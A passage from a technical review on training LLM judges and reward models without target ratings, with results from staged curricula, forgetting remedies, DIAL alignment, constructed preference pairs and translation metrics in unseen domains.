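Training the first stage on BERTScore or entailment labels improved the final judge, while training it on BLEU or ROUGE labels made the judge worse. BLEU and ROUGE measure word overlap, and both track human judgment poorly. A large first stage with automatic labels can therefore make the judge worse if those labels are a poor substitute for human judgment.

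### A three-step curriculum for translation quality

Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami and colleagues worked on quality estimation, which means scoring a translation without a reference. The score to predict is the amount of editing that the translation needs. They put a mixed stage between the general data and the specific data:

1. Train on a large general dataset until the loss stops improving.
2. Continue on a mixture of general and target data.
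3. Finish on target data for one language pair.

In *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026), the general dataset has about 3.4 million machine translations from English into Italian, each scored by comparing it with an edited version. The target data covers four other language pairs, with 7,000 training examples each. The table shows the correlations between the true editing scores and the predictions of XLM-R, a multilingual model.

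| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Romanian–English | Russian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Target pair only | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Step 1 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| All three steps | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

The Basque team's judge is in the same position as the model after step 1, which had seen no labels from any of these pairs. That model learned a good deal about translation quality in general, but did worse than training on the target pair alone in all four cases. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami and colleagues attribute the high Romanian score to Romanian's kinship with Italian. But Romanian was also the easiest pair for the target-only judge, and step 1 almost matched target-only training on Russian, which is not closely related to Italian.

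Some of the gain from using all three steps may come from extra target data rather than from staging. In this version of the experiment, step 2 pooled the target data for all four pairs, so the staged judge learned from 28,000 target examples, while the target-only judge learned from 7,000. The results also don't include a run that skips step 2, so it is unclear how much that step contributed.

The same experiment offers some evidence on finishing with the nearest ratings. Each final judge specialized in one pair, but Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami and colleagues tested it on the other three as well. That gives 12 cases in which the last stage used a neighbouring task instead of the target. In eight of them, the last stage improved on the model from step 2, and in four it made it worse. The average change was a gain of 0.02, but the range was wide. Finishing on English–Chinese raised the Russian–English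 correlation from 0.31 to 0.43, while finishing on Russian–English lowered the English–German one from 0.38 to 0.25. The Basque team would be taking a similar gamble, and without target ratings it wouldn't know which way the gamble had gone. (Its position is also somewhat worse, because here step 2 had already included some data from every pair.)

No stage included English–Czech data. On that pair, judges fine-tuned last on English–German or English–Chinese both reached 0.49, compared with 0.46 for Russian–English and 0.39 for Romanian–English. Russian is the closest of these languages to Czech, but the two pairs that translate out of English, like the test pair, transferred better. This suggests that ratings from the most closely related language don't always transfer best. Pairs out of English didn't consistently do better on English–Japanese, where English–Chinese was again the best last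 stage (0.23) but Romanian–English (0.20) came ahead of English–German (0.18).

### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

When a model trains on one dataset after another, it often gets worse at what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the loss in the new stage covers only the new data, so nothing in training discourages changes that spoil the model's answers on the old data. Marek and colleagues showed an extreme case with a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. According to *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), forgetting is to be expected even with a small dataset and few steps.

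Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami and colleagues measured forgetting in their translation judges by running the general English–Italian test after each step. The correlation was 0.64 after step 1 and 0.65 after the mixed step, then fell to between 0.47 and 0.59 after the last step, depending on the language pair. They call the loss small and in most cases acceptable.

That is reasonable for a judge that will only ever score the pair it finished on. Forgetting is a greater risk for a team without target ratings, because its last stage isn't the target task and the judge may forget skills in that stage that the target needs. A model can also lose abilities it had before any training as a judge, such as knowledge of facts or of Basque. This loss may be part of why Zubiaga and colleagues' large judge got worse at assessing factuality and logic.

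#### Replaying earlier data

The best-supported remedy is replay, which means including some earlier data in the new stage. Marek and colleagues write the total loss as

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the old behaviour. The replay term can be the ordinary training loss on old examples. It can also be the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on old texts, which penalizes any change in those predictions. In their experiments with language models of up to about a billion parameters, the KL version almost eliminated forgetting.

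Replaying data from a judge's earlier training stages is easy because the team still has the ratings. The team can mix some of the broad ratings into the last stage, much as the translation curriculum does in step 2. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general data also improved results on the new task.

What the base model knew from the start is harder to protect because most developers don't publish their training data. One substitute is text that the model itself generates. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document, it produced text much like its training data, and replaying this text with the KL penalty worked well. Public web text also worked, but only with the KL penalty. Ordinary training on it caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn another kind of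 text.

Yu and colleagues used a simpler version of this for a 32B judge, adding one part general chat data to every four parts judging data. The judge did about as well on chat benchmarks as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary chat version of the same base model. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the mixing was responsible, because their tests of stages and data size don't isolate the effect of the chat data.

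#### Adapters, model size and averaged weights

Low-rank adapters, such as LoRA, do not change the model's original weights, but the evidence on whether this prevents forgetting is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) cites research in which LoRA reduced forgetting but gave worse results on the new task. When Marek and colleagues trained a general model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. However, removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. Adapters also combine easily with replay, as *MSSR* (2026) points out, because replay changes only the data.

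The small size of the Basque team's model could be a handicap here. Marek and colleagues found that a small model trained on a very large amount of text has little spare capacity, so it has to overwrite old knowledge to store new knowledge. Many recent small models were trained this way. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites an earlier study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model may not reduce forgetting.

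The training method may also matter. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites evidence that reinforcement learning causes considerably less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. This fits the results of Meta's image-safety experiment.

Another option is to average the weights of the model before and after a stage:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

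With $\alpha = 0.5$, the resulting model lies halfway between the two. This needs no further training and leaves only one model to run. None of the teams behind these staged judges tried it, so its value for judging is uncertain. Choosing a good $\alpha$ also requires ratings. The Basque team could test the halfway model as another candidate on its held-out task.

### Stages that teach different skills

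For some recent judges, each training stage teaches a different skill, rather than moving the model from distant ratings to near ones. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8B model in three stages on data derived from one collection of judging records.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on examples that include a rubric, reasoning and a verdict. The second uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. Here the better output is a judgment that follows the rubric, and the worse one is swayed by something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. The last stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its verdicts on single answers agree with its verdicts on the same answers in pairs.

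Yang and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out each stage. On the human-annotated PandaLM test set, F1 averaged over the three possible verdicts was 54.1 for the untrained model and 72.2 for the full version.

| Stage | Meant to teach | F1 without this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Following the rubric | 68.7 |
| Direct preference optimization | Ignoring order, length and formatting | 70.1 |
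| Reinforcement learning | Giving matching verdicts on single answers and pairs | 69.5 |

Any two of the stages produced most of the improvement, which suggests that the skills overlap more than their descriptions imply. The last stage was also meant to prevent contradictions between scores and comparisons, but the full judge's scores and comparisons still agreed only 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the untrained model. Yang and colleagues removed stages in this test but didn't reorder them, so it doesn't show whether the order matters.

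Yu and colleagues split their training questions by difficulty. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers whose correct ranking they already knew. When it chose correctly with the answers shown in either order, they used its written judgments for supervised fine-tuning. They used the remaining questions for DPO, training the judge on its own correct and incorrect attempts.

On RewardBench, the ordinary chat model scored 87.0. The first stage alone brought the base model to 87.7, DPO alone brought the chat model to 91.8, and both stages together reached 92.7. Most of the gain therefore came from the harder examples, and the first stage added about one point to the score from DPO alone. A team with no target ratings can use a later stage to concentrate on source items that the judge still gets wrong. The team still needs reliable source ratings to identify those items, and the later stage does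 not correct labelling shift.

### A worked example: false statements in news summaries

A small experiment in Yan's *Out-of-Domain Finetuning to Bootstrap Hallucination Detection* shows how misleading the result of a first stage can be. The target task was to detect news summaries that contradict or go beyond the article, with ratings from the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB). Yan used 500 news articles, each with one accurate summary and one false one, and held out 100 of the articles for testing, so no article appeared in both the training and test data.

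The false summaries are hard to spot. One article reports that, after a complaint, vehicles and pedestrians will board an Isle of Wight ferry separately, which may slow the service. Its false summary describes the launch of a new service after a complaint. Most of the summary's words fit the article, but the ferry has been running since 1859.

The source ratings came from the Unified Summarization Benchmark (USB), which is based on Wikipedia. People edited summary sentences, and the version before each edit is labelled inconsistent and the version after it consistent. In one pair the label fits, because the editor removed an actress's date of birth that wasn't in the source text. But some edits only corrected grammar, and in one of those pairs the "inconsistent" sentence just lacks the word "the".

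Yan started with a version of BART, an older language model, that had already been trained on MNLI to recognize when one sentence contradicts another. The judge's score for a summary was the probability it gave that the summary contradicted the article. Yan fine-tuned the model with a form of LoRA on USB alone, on FIB alone, or on USB and then FIB. Training on FIB took 10 passes over the data in both setups that used it.

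The test set contains 100 false and 100 accurate summaries, so random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.5. The counts below are calculated from Yan's precision and recall figures at a cut-off of 0.8.

| Training | Area under the curve | Summaries flagged | False summaries caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | – | – |
| USB only | 0.60 | 17 | 10 |
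| FIB only | 0.69 | 3 | 2 |
| USB, then FIB | 0.85 | 55 | 50 |

After USB training, the judge caught 10 false summaries and wrongly flagged seven accurate ones. An editor would have little use for it. With FIB training added, it caught half of the false summaries, with only five false alarms. (The FIB-only judge looks worse than the USB-only one by the counts, but its area under the curve is higher. It ranks summaries better and rarely gives a probability above 0.8, so a lower cut-off would suit it.)

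USB training alone raised the area under the curve by only 0.04, but doing it before FIB training raised the final area by 0.16. Yan attributes this to the model learning something useful from USB that didn't show until it had FIB labels. Something similar happened with QNLI and ASNQ in the TANDA experiments.

Choosing a better cut-off wouldn't solve the problem. The USB judge's area was only 0.60, so it ranked false summaries above accurate ones only slightly more often than chance. What it had learned was almost no use for judging news until it was also trained on FIB labels. A team without target ratings therefore can't assume that a disappointing first stage has taught the judge anything useful for the target task. If the team expects to collect target ratings later, though, a weak result alone isn't a reason to discard that stage.

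Yan reports only one run of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gaps. With 200 test summaries, the step from 0.56 to 0.60 could easily be noise, though the step from 0.69 to 0.85 is less likely to be. The two-stage judge also trained for longer in total, and no run trained for the same extra time on FIB. Because of the flawed labels, it is unclear what the model learned from USB. Its area under the curve on USB itself rose from 0.62 to 0.92, but some of that gain may reflect an ability to spot bad grammar.

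The sources also differ on the number of training passes over USB. Yan's article gives three, while the code repository's description, which Ecosyste.ms' *Visualizing Finetunes* reproduces, gives ten. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code and try both.

Yan expected that mixing the two datasets in a single stage would work just as well. A tutorial by the AI company Mistral tried this with a stronger model, Mistral 7B. After training on the mixture, the model was more than 90% accurate on FIB, while the company's larger model, given only a prompt, was just over 80% accurate. The tutorial doesn't show how much USB contributed, because the mixed run lasted 200 steps and the run on FIB alone lasted 35. Still, the result suggests that the order of the datasets may matter less than having some target labels among them.

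The number of labels was small. Yan's second stage used 800 labelled summaries, two for each of 400 articles. BLEURT, which had been through only its synthetic stage, became competitive on WebNLG with 836 rated pairs. If the Basque team could pay for several hundred ratings of its own answers, a staged run would have a proper adapt step, and the broad ratings might prove far more useful than they had seemed.

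## Using target texts that nobody has rated

Even if the Basque team can't pay for ratings, it has thousands of answers from its own service that none of the training stages so far has used. It can train the judge further on the raw text, train it to represent Basque and English answers in the same way, or have a model supply the missing labels.

### Continued training on the target's texts

The simplest option is to continue training the base model to predict the next word, using target texts. A model that knows how the service's questions and answers usually run may understand them better when it judges them.

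As a baseline in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on English Reddit answers with human preferences while also training it to predict the next word of unrated target texts. The target texts were posts from three Reddit forums, machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Across the nine combinations of forum and language, adding next-word prediction beat training on the English preferences alone in five, tied in one and lost in three. Average accuracy was 0.62 with both methods. On the legal advice forum, adding next-word prediction raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.64 in Korean but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.56 in Thai.

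One likely reason is that training a model to predict the next word makes every answer in the training text more probable to it, including the wrong ones. The model may also learn style first. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), models trained further on clinical text adopted a clinical register well before their answers became more factually accurate. Those models wrote answers rather than judging them, but a judge could similarly learn how Basque answers sound without getting better at checking them.

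*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant whose training task is closer to judging. Before the model is trained on any preferences, it learns to write two different responses to each prompt, the kind of pair it will later compare. The table shows four models' accuracy at judging summaries. All four were also trained on 5,000 rated summary pairs from the target task.

| Unrated pairs used first | Accuracy |
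|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Target summaries only | 74.7% |

Target texts worked best, but more than half of the gain came from pairs unrelated to summaries. Every model had target ratings, so these results don't show what the Basque team would get without them. On RewardBench, where GRAM had no target ratings, the method raised an 8B judge's average score from 80.0 to 85.1. The unrated pairs in that test were general, so a team could do this step without any target texts.

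### DIAL: making source and target look alike

If a judge that has learned to tell good English answers from bad ones represents Korean answers in a different region of its internal space, the boundary it learned may not separate good Korean answers from bad ones. DIAL, Wu and Choudhury's method, trains the judge to place source and target texts in the same region while it learns the source preferences. Das and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained a model to ignore the differences between answers and product reviews.

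DIAL adds two small networks to a language model that turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a vector, called an embedding. The reward head turns the embedding into a score $r(x, y)$, which is the judge's output. The critic head turns it into another number, $d(x, y)$, which is used only to measure how far apart the source and target embeddings are.

The measure is the Wasserstein distance. Think of each set of embeddings as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. If the source embeddings lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the target embeddings at 3 and 4, everything has to move 3 units, so the distance is 3. An equivalent definition is easier to train with:

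$$W_1(P, Q) = \sup_{\|g\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[g(z)].$$

Here $g$ is any scoring function whose output changes by at most 1 when its input moves by 1. The distance is the largest gap such a function can create between the two averages. In the example, $g(z) = -z$ gives averages of −0.5 and −3.5, a gap of 3 again. Unlike KL divergence, this distance is still informative when the two sets don't overlap, which may well be true of English and Korean at the start.

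The critic plays the part of $g$. DIAL therefore has two losses, one for preferences and one for distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{src}} = -\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}} = \mathbb{E}_{S}[d(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[d(x, y)].$$

The first falls when the judge scores the preferred source answer $y^+$ above the rejected one $y^-$ ($\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability). The second needs no ratings at all. One training iteration goes like this:

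1. Draw a batch of four rated source examples and four unrated target examples, and compute their embeddings.
2. Freeze the language model and train the critic to make $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}}$ as large as possible. A penalty on steep changes keeps the critic close to the limit on $g$. Wu and Choudhury update the critic three times per iteration.
3. Freeze the critic and train the language model to make $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}}$ small, which pulls the two sets of embeddings together.
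4. Train the language model and the reward head to lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{src}}$ on the rated source pairs.

If this works, the critic ends up unable to distinguish the two sets, and the team can discard the critic and keep the reward head. Every run took less than 24 hours on a single GPU.

### Where alignment closes the gap

The last column shows results for a judge trained on target labels, which are roughly the best that alignment could achieve. The figures are accuracies except in the last row, which gives Pearson correlations with human scores.

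| Source and target | Source only | With next-word training on target | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, English to Korean | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Simple explanations, English to Chinese | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Legal advice, formal rewrites to original posts | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Safety, ten rated examples to the full set | 0.845 | 0.733 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
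| Short arguments to full essays | 0.516 | 0.567 | 0.577 | 0.857 |

DIAL's largest gain among the nine language combinations was on Korean legal advice, where it closed nearly all of the gap between source-only training and training on target labels. The average rose from 0.62 with source-only training to 0.66 with DIAL, the same as with target labels. In the Chinese row, source-only training already matched training on target labels, so there was no gap to close.

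On essays, DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap. The source texts were fragments of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, of about 10 to 100 words, while the targets were whole essays of 200 to 600 words. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the tasks were too different for the embeddings to align well. A single rebuttal can't show whether an essay is well organized, and people grading a whole essay may also weigh things that people grading a fragment don't. The Korean posts were easier because they are translations of posts from the same English forum as their source texts, so each has a close English counterpart, and the preferences are those of the original readers.

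The target texts may have contributed little even to the small gain on essays. Another baseline, which trained the model to write the preferred source answers without using any essays, also reached 0.567. Its Spearman correlation was slightly higher than DIAL's, at 0.562 compared with 0.556.

The safety row differs from the others because its ten rated examples come from the target itself. DIAL's accuracy depended on which ten were used, ranging from 0.85 to 0.97 across three random samples. Still, ten rated examples and a lot of unrated text worked far better than one might expect, and the Basque team could rate ten pairs in an afternoon. But the safety task was easy, since a judge trained on all the labels was almost perfect.

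### What DIAL's theorem assumes

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on the target error. Let $f$ be the true reward function, which determines the better answer in each pair, and let $\varepsilon(r, f)$ be roughly the probability that the judge picks the worse one. If $K$ limits how quickly the judge's score can change as the text changes, then

$$\varepsilon_T(r, f) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(r, f) + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T),$$

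where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the source and target distributions of prompts and responses. DIAL's two losses correspond to the two terms on the right.

The Ben-David bound has a third term, $\lambda$, for disagreement between source and target raters. It is missing here because both errors use the same $f$, which amounts to assuming no labelling shift.

The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the telephone help line. Its staff want shorter answers than the source raters do, so no single $f$ describes both groups, even if the answers are identical and the distance is 0.

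The theorem also needs an assumption that Wu and Choudhury don't state. Their proof accounts for changes in the judge's scores between similar texts, but not for changes in the correct verdict. Adding "not" to an answer can make it false, so the better answer in a pair can switch between two very similar texts. The bound can then fail even when everyone follows the same rule.

Wu and Choudhury give an example in which alignment succeeds but the judge learns the wrong rule. The judge has to pick the odd one out from a list, which contains four fruits and a vegetable in the source task and four vegetables and a fruit in the target task. It can learn "pick whatever isn't a fruit", which is right on every source list, and still arrange its embeddings so that the critic can't separate the two tasks. Both losses are then low, but the judge is wrong on every target list.

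Varied data makes this shortcut harder to learn. In the DIAL experiment, the odd item could come from any of four other food categories. DIAL beat source-only training in all 20 pairings of source and target category, with an average accuracy of 0.56 against 0.32, where guessing would give 0.20. The Basque team should therefore align on a wide range of its questions rather than one popular topic.

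Another risk arises when the share of good answers differs between the source and target tasks, because the critic compares whole populations. In Wu and Choudhury's preference data, the shares were equal because every pair on both sides had one preferred and one rejected answer. Suppose instead that half of the source answers are bad but only a tenth of the Basque service's answers are. To make the populations match, the model has to represent another 40% of the Basque answers, all of them good, the way it represents bad source answers. Peng and colleagues designed their weighted version of alignment for this problem, but a team without ratings can only estimate the right weights.

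DIAL is also harder to run than ordinary fine-tuning, because the critic and the language model are trained against each other, which can make training unstable. To prevent this, Wu and Choudhury used a lower learning rate for one task and more weight decay for another. The Basque team would have to choose such settings without seeing their effect on target accuracy.

### Letting the judge label its own training data

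The team can also label the target texts by machine and run an ordinary adapt step on those labels, instead of aligning embeddings. In the oldest version, the team trains the judge on source ratings and has it label the unrated pairs. The team then keeps only the labels in which the judge is highly confident, retrains the judge on them and repeats the process. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) applies this method to reward models. The confidence threshold is essential because training the judge on all of its own labels would leave it unchanged.

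These labels can help with input shift, because the judge may extend what it has learned on easy Basque answers to harder ones. But they make labelling shift worse, because a judge that learned from the source raters to favour fuller answers will mark the long ones as better with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

A stronger model can supply the labels instead. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested this on models that write text rather than judge it. After training only on summaries of Reddit posts, Llama 3.1 8B wrote news summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to the human-written ones 36% of the time. Training on the human news summaries raised that to 55%. Training on summaries by a larger model raised it to 83%, but also made the outputs less varied.

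That is a large gain, but using the method to train a judge would be risky. Karouzos and colleagues built their preference pairs by treating the larger model's text as better than the existing reference text, so a judge trained on such pairs could learn to prefer text that sounds like the larger model. The evaluation might not reveal this, because another language model chose the winners.

### Pairs with a known winner

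Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoid having to judge which answer is better by producing a worse one on purpose. Their method has five steps:

1. Take an instruction that a person wrote, and have a model answer it.
2. Have the model write a similar instruction with a different meaning, and answer that one well.
3. Treat the second answer as the worse reply to the original instruction.
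4. Ask the judge 15 times which reply is better, with its reasoning. Keep one judgment that picks the intended winner, or drop the pair if there is none.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the kept judgments, then use the improved judge to repeat step 4.

For the Basque service, the original question might be how to renew a driving licence, and the altered one how to replace a lost licence. Both answers would be fluent and perhaps equally accurate, so the judge has to distinguish them by which question each one answers. Altering the question works better than asking for a bad answer, which gave the judge a score of 80.7 on RewardBench after one round, compared with about 84 for altered questions.

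Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, extended the idea to questions about images. For open questions, such as requests for a caption, their model wrote an answer and then a version with wrong details, in one example changing a downtown skyline to a quiet suburb. For questions with a short answer, the model answered 16 times. If the most common answer occurred at least five times, it counted as the better one, and a random different answer counted as the worse one. Lin and colleagues kept a judgment only if the judge picked the intended winner in both orders of presentation.

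The text judge in the table started as Llama 3 70B and went through five rounds. The image judge started as Llama 3.2 11B and went through four. Neither used human preference labels in these rounds.

| Judge and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text, RewardBench overall | 75.4 | 88.3 |
| Text, RewardBench "Chat Hard" | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| Text, RewardBench "Chat" | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Text, HelpSteer2 human ratings | 65.5 | 71.0 |
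| Text, MT-Bench human votes | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| Image, VL-RewardBench overall | 38.3 | 53.8 |
| Image, Multimodal RewardBench, questions about images | 56.5 | 68.9 |
| Image, Multimodal RewardBench, general | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| Image, Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 31.7 | 32.9 |

(The abstract of Lin and colleagues' paper gives 0.51 for VL-RewardBench, but the results table gives 0.538.)

On RewardBench, the judge trained on constructed pairs scored higher than the same base model trained on HelpSteer2's human ratings, which reached 85.6 after one round of training and 87.0 after repeated rounds. The judge trained on constructed pairs gained most on Chat Hard, where the test pairs resemble its training data. Many of them come from LLMBar, which also includes losing answers made by responding to a similar but different instruction.

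Agreement with people improved much less. On MT-Bench, where people voted for the better of two chatbot answers, agreement ranged from 77.5% to 79.0% over the five rounds with no clear trend. It improved more on HelpSteer2, so the judge does learn something that people care about from the constructed pairs.

The image judge improved most on errors like those in its training pairs, such as false details in a description. Its safety score barely changed, and Lin and colleagues note that they created no harmful or biased answers for training. They stopped training when the scores on one of the two benchmarks levelled off. The VL-RewardBench score went from 52.1 in the second round to 48.8 in the third and 53.8 in the fourth, so a team without labels could easily stop at a worse version.

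### What constructed pairs can't teach

The two texts in a constructed pair differ in whatever way their designer thought of. For the Basque service, the team could change a date in an answer, remove a required document from a list, or answer a related question instead of the one asked. The team knows that each change makes the answer worse, so the judge can learn to notice such faults in the service's own texts and language.

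Constructed pairs can't reveal people's taste. The team can easily produce a short and a long version of the same correct answer, but it can't label the pair without knowing which one its users prefer. Like other comparisons, constructed pairs also can't teach the judge a pass mark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that already matches human preferences reasonably well. This matters in step 4, where a pair enters training only if the judge picks the intended winner at least once. Lin and colleagues' stricter filter kept 19% of the data in the first round and 43% by the fourth.

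Inserted errors can also be too easy to spot. *World Models in Words* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained to prefer physically valid explanations to ones with inserted errors. It chose correctly 79% of the time on new kinds of inserted error, but 71% of the time on errors that a model had made naturally. The Basque team could narrow this gap by collecting mistakes from its service's answers and imitating them in the errors it inserts.

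Sometimes the intended winner isn't the better answer. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a judge alongside a model that writes tasks (the challenger) and a model that solves them (the solver). In one kind of pair, they assumed that the solver's answer was better than the challenger's, and in the other, that an answer assembled from smaller subtasks was better than one written in a single attempt. They then used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the labels.

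The solver's answer won 87.9% of the comparisons at first, but only about 66% later, when the tasks had become harder. The assembled answer won 21.1% at first, so nearly four out of five labels were backwards, but it won 70–80% later. Training on both kinds of pair still improved the judge on RM-Bench, a benchmark unrelated to these pairs. The Basque team would do well to read a sample of its constructed pairs before training on them, because a plausible rule for picking the winner can mislabel most of them.

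The judge in J-Zero also started as a ready-made reward model, so it had already learned preferences before its "zero data" training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many self-trained judges still depend on supervised training at the start, prompts written by people, or judging formats that people defined.

*CASTLE* (2026) covers a search service with no user traffic to learn from. It generates queries from contrasting pairs of listings, so each query comes with its relevance labels. The Basque team could try something similar by giving a model two official documents on related subjects and having it write a question that only one of them answers.

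### Labels that have to fit together

A newer group of methods looks for labels that make sense as a set. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) gives a language model all the unrated examples and searches for labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that make each label easy to predict from the others:

$$\max_{y_1, \dots, y_N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i, \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j \ne i}\big).$$

If a model already distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, labels that follow its distinction should predict one another well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on such labels got 71.3–75.4% of moral judgments right, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes judges of single reasoning steps that are trained without human labels and are competitive with judges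 trained on expert annotations.

These results are encouraging, but labels can be consistent with each other and still track the wrong feature. For example, labels that divided the Basque answers into long and short ones would be perfectly consistent. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), the method succeeds when the model's existing assumptions about the data are close to the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several ways of getting labels without adequate human supervision. All of them did worse when the data had a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth, and they were often overconfident on questions of value. According to the same paper, such failures can go unnoticed without true labels.

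A few human answers can help where the model's beliefs don't match a group's. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people from different countries would answer survey questions. For the three groups on which ICM did worst, people supplied four labels each on the questions where the model was least certain, and ICM then inferred the rest again. Accuracy improved substantially for all three, and most for Nigeria, at 33%. The Basque team could do the same by asking a few of its users about the answers on which its judge is least certain.

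## How a transferred judge goes wrong, and the signs

The Basque team's judge, trained on borrowed ratings, may agree well with people on held-out source examples and still do badly on the service's own answers. Some kinds of failure leave signs that the team can spot without any ratings.

### Weak performance in a new field

Most judges of machine translation learn from ratings collected for WMT, the annual competition whose ratings also trained BLEURT. Its texts come from much the same fields each year, such as news, so the next competition is an easy test for a judge trained on earlier ones. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested such judges on abstracts of biomedical papers instead. Forty-six linguists with experience of medical texts marked errors in translations by 21 systems, producing about 25,000 ratings in 11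 language directions.

The judge studied most closely was COMET. It uses a multilingual language model to turn the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation into vectors. A small network then uses the vectors to predict the human score. COMET is trained first on direct assessments, in which a rater gives each translation one overall score, and then on MQM ratings, in which a rater marks each error and its severity, and the errors determine the score. Both sets of ratings come from WMT, so for a biomedical user both stages train on ratings from other tasks.

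Correlations on two test sets aren't directly comparable, because they also depend on how good the translations are and how noisy the ratings are. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each judge's lead over three surface metrics (BLEU, ChrF and TER), which count matching words or characters and aren't trained on ratings. These metrics' average Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.142 on WMT and 0.168 on the biomedical texts. The leads below are calculated from the paper's raw scores.

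| Metric | Trained on ratings? | WMT | Biomedical | Lead on WMT | Lead on biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, both stages | Yes | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET, first stage only | Yes | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, no reference | No | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | 0.099 |
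| GEMBA, a prompted judge | Unknown | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

The two-stage COMET lost more than half its lead, and BLEURT fell behind the surface metrics. The surface metrics are an unstable baseline, since BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213 while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. But the raw scores show the same pattern. All seven metrics fine-tuned on ratings did worse on the biomedical texts. Three metrics that use a language model without such training did better, but GEMBA, which prompts an older GPT model, fell furthest of all, so fine-tuning isn't the only possible cause of a drop.

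COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical texts. The first-stage version scored 0.284, ahead of Prism at 0.267 and BLEU at 0.213. A team with no biomedical ratings would have been right to choose it, but the WMT results would have led the team to greatly overestimate how well it would do.

#### Weak from the start, with little to forget

Catastrophic forgetting could explain the gap. If it did, COMET's biomedical correlation would start high and fall as training on WMT ratings continued. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET on three language pairs, with zero to eight passes over the data in each stage.

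| Passes, first stage | Passes, second stage | WMT | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.285 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.323 | 0.270 |

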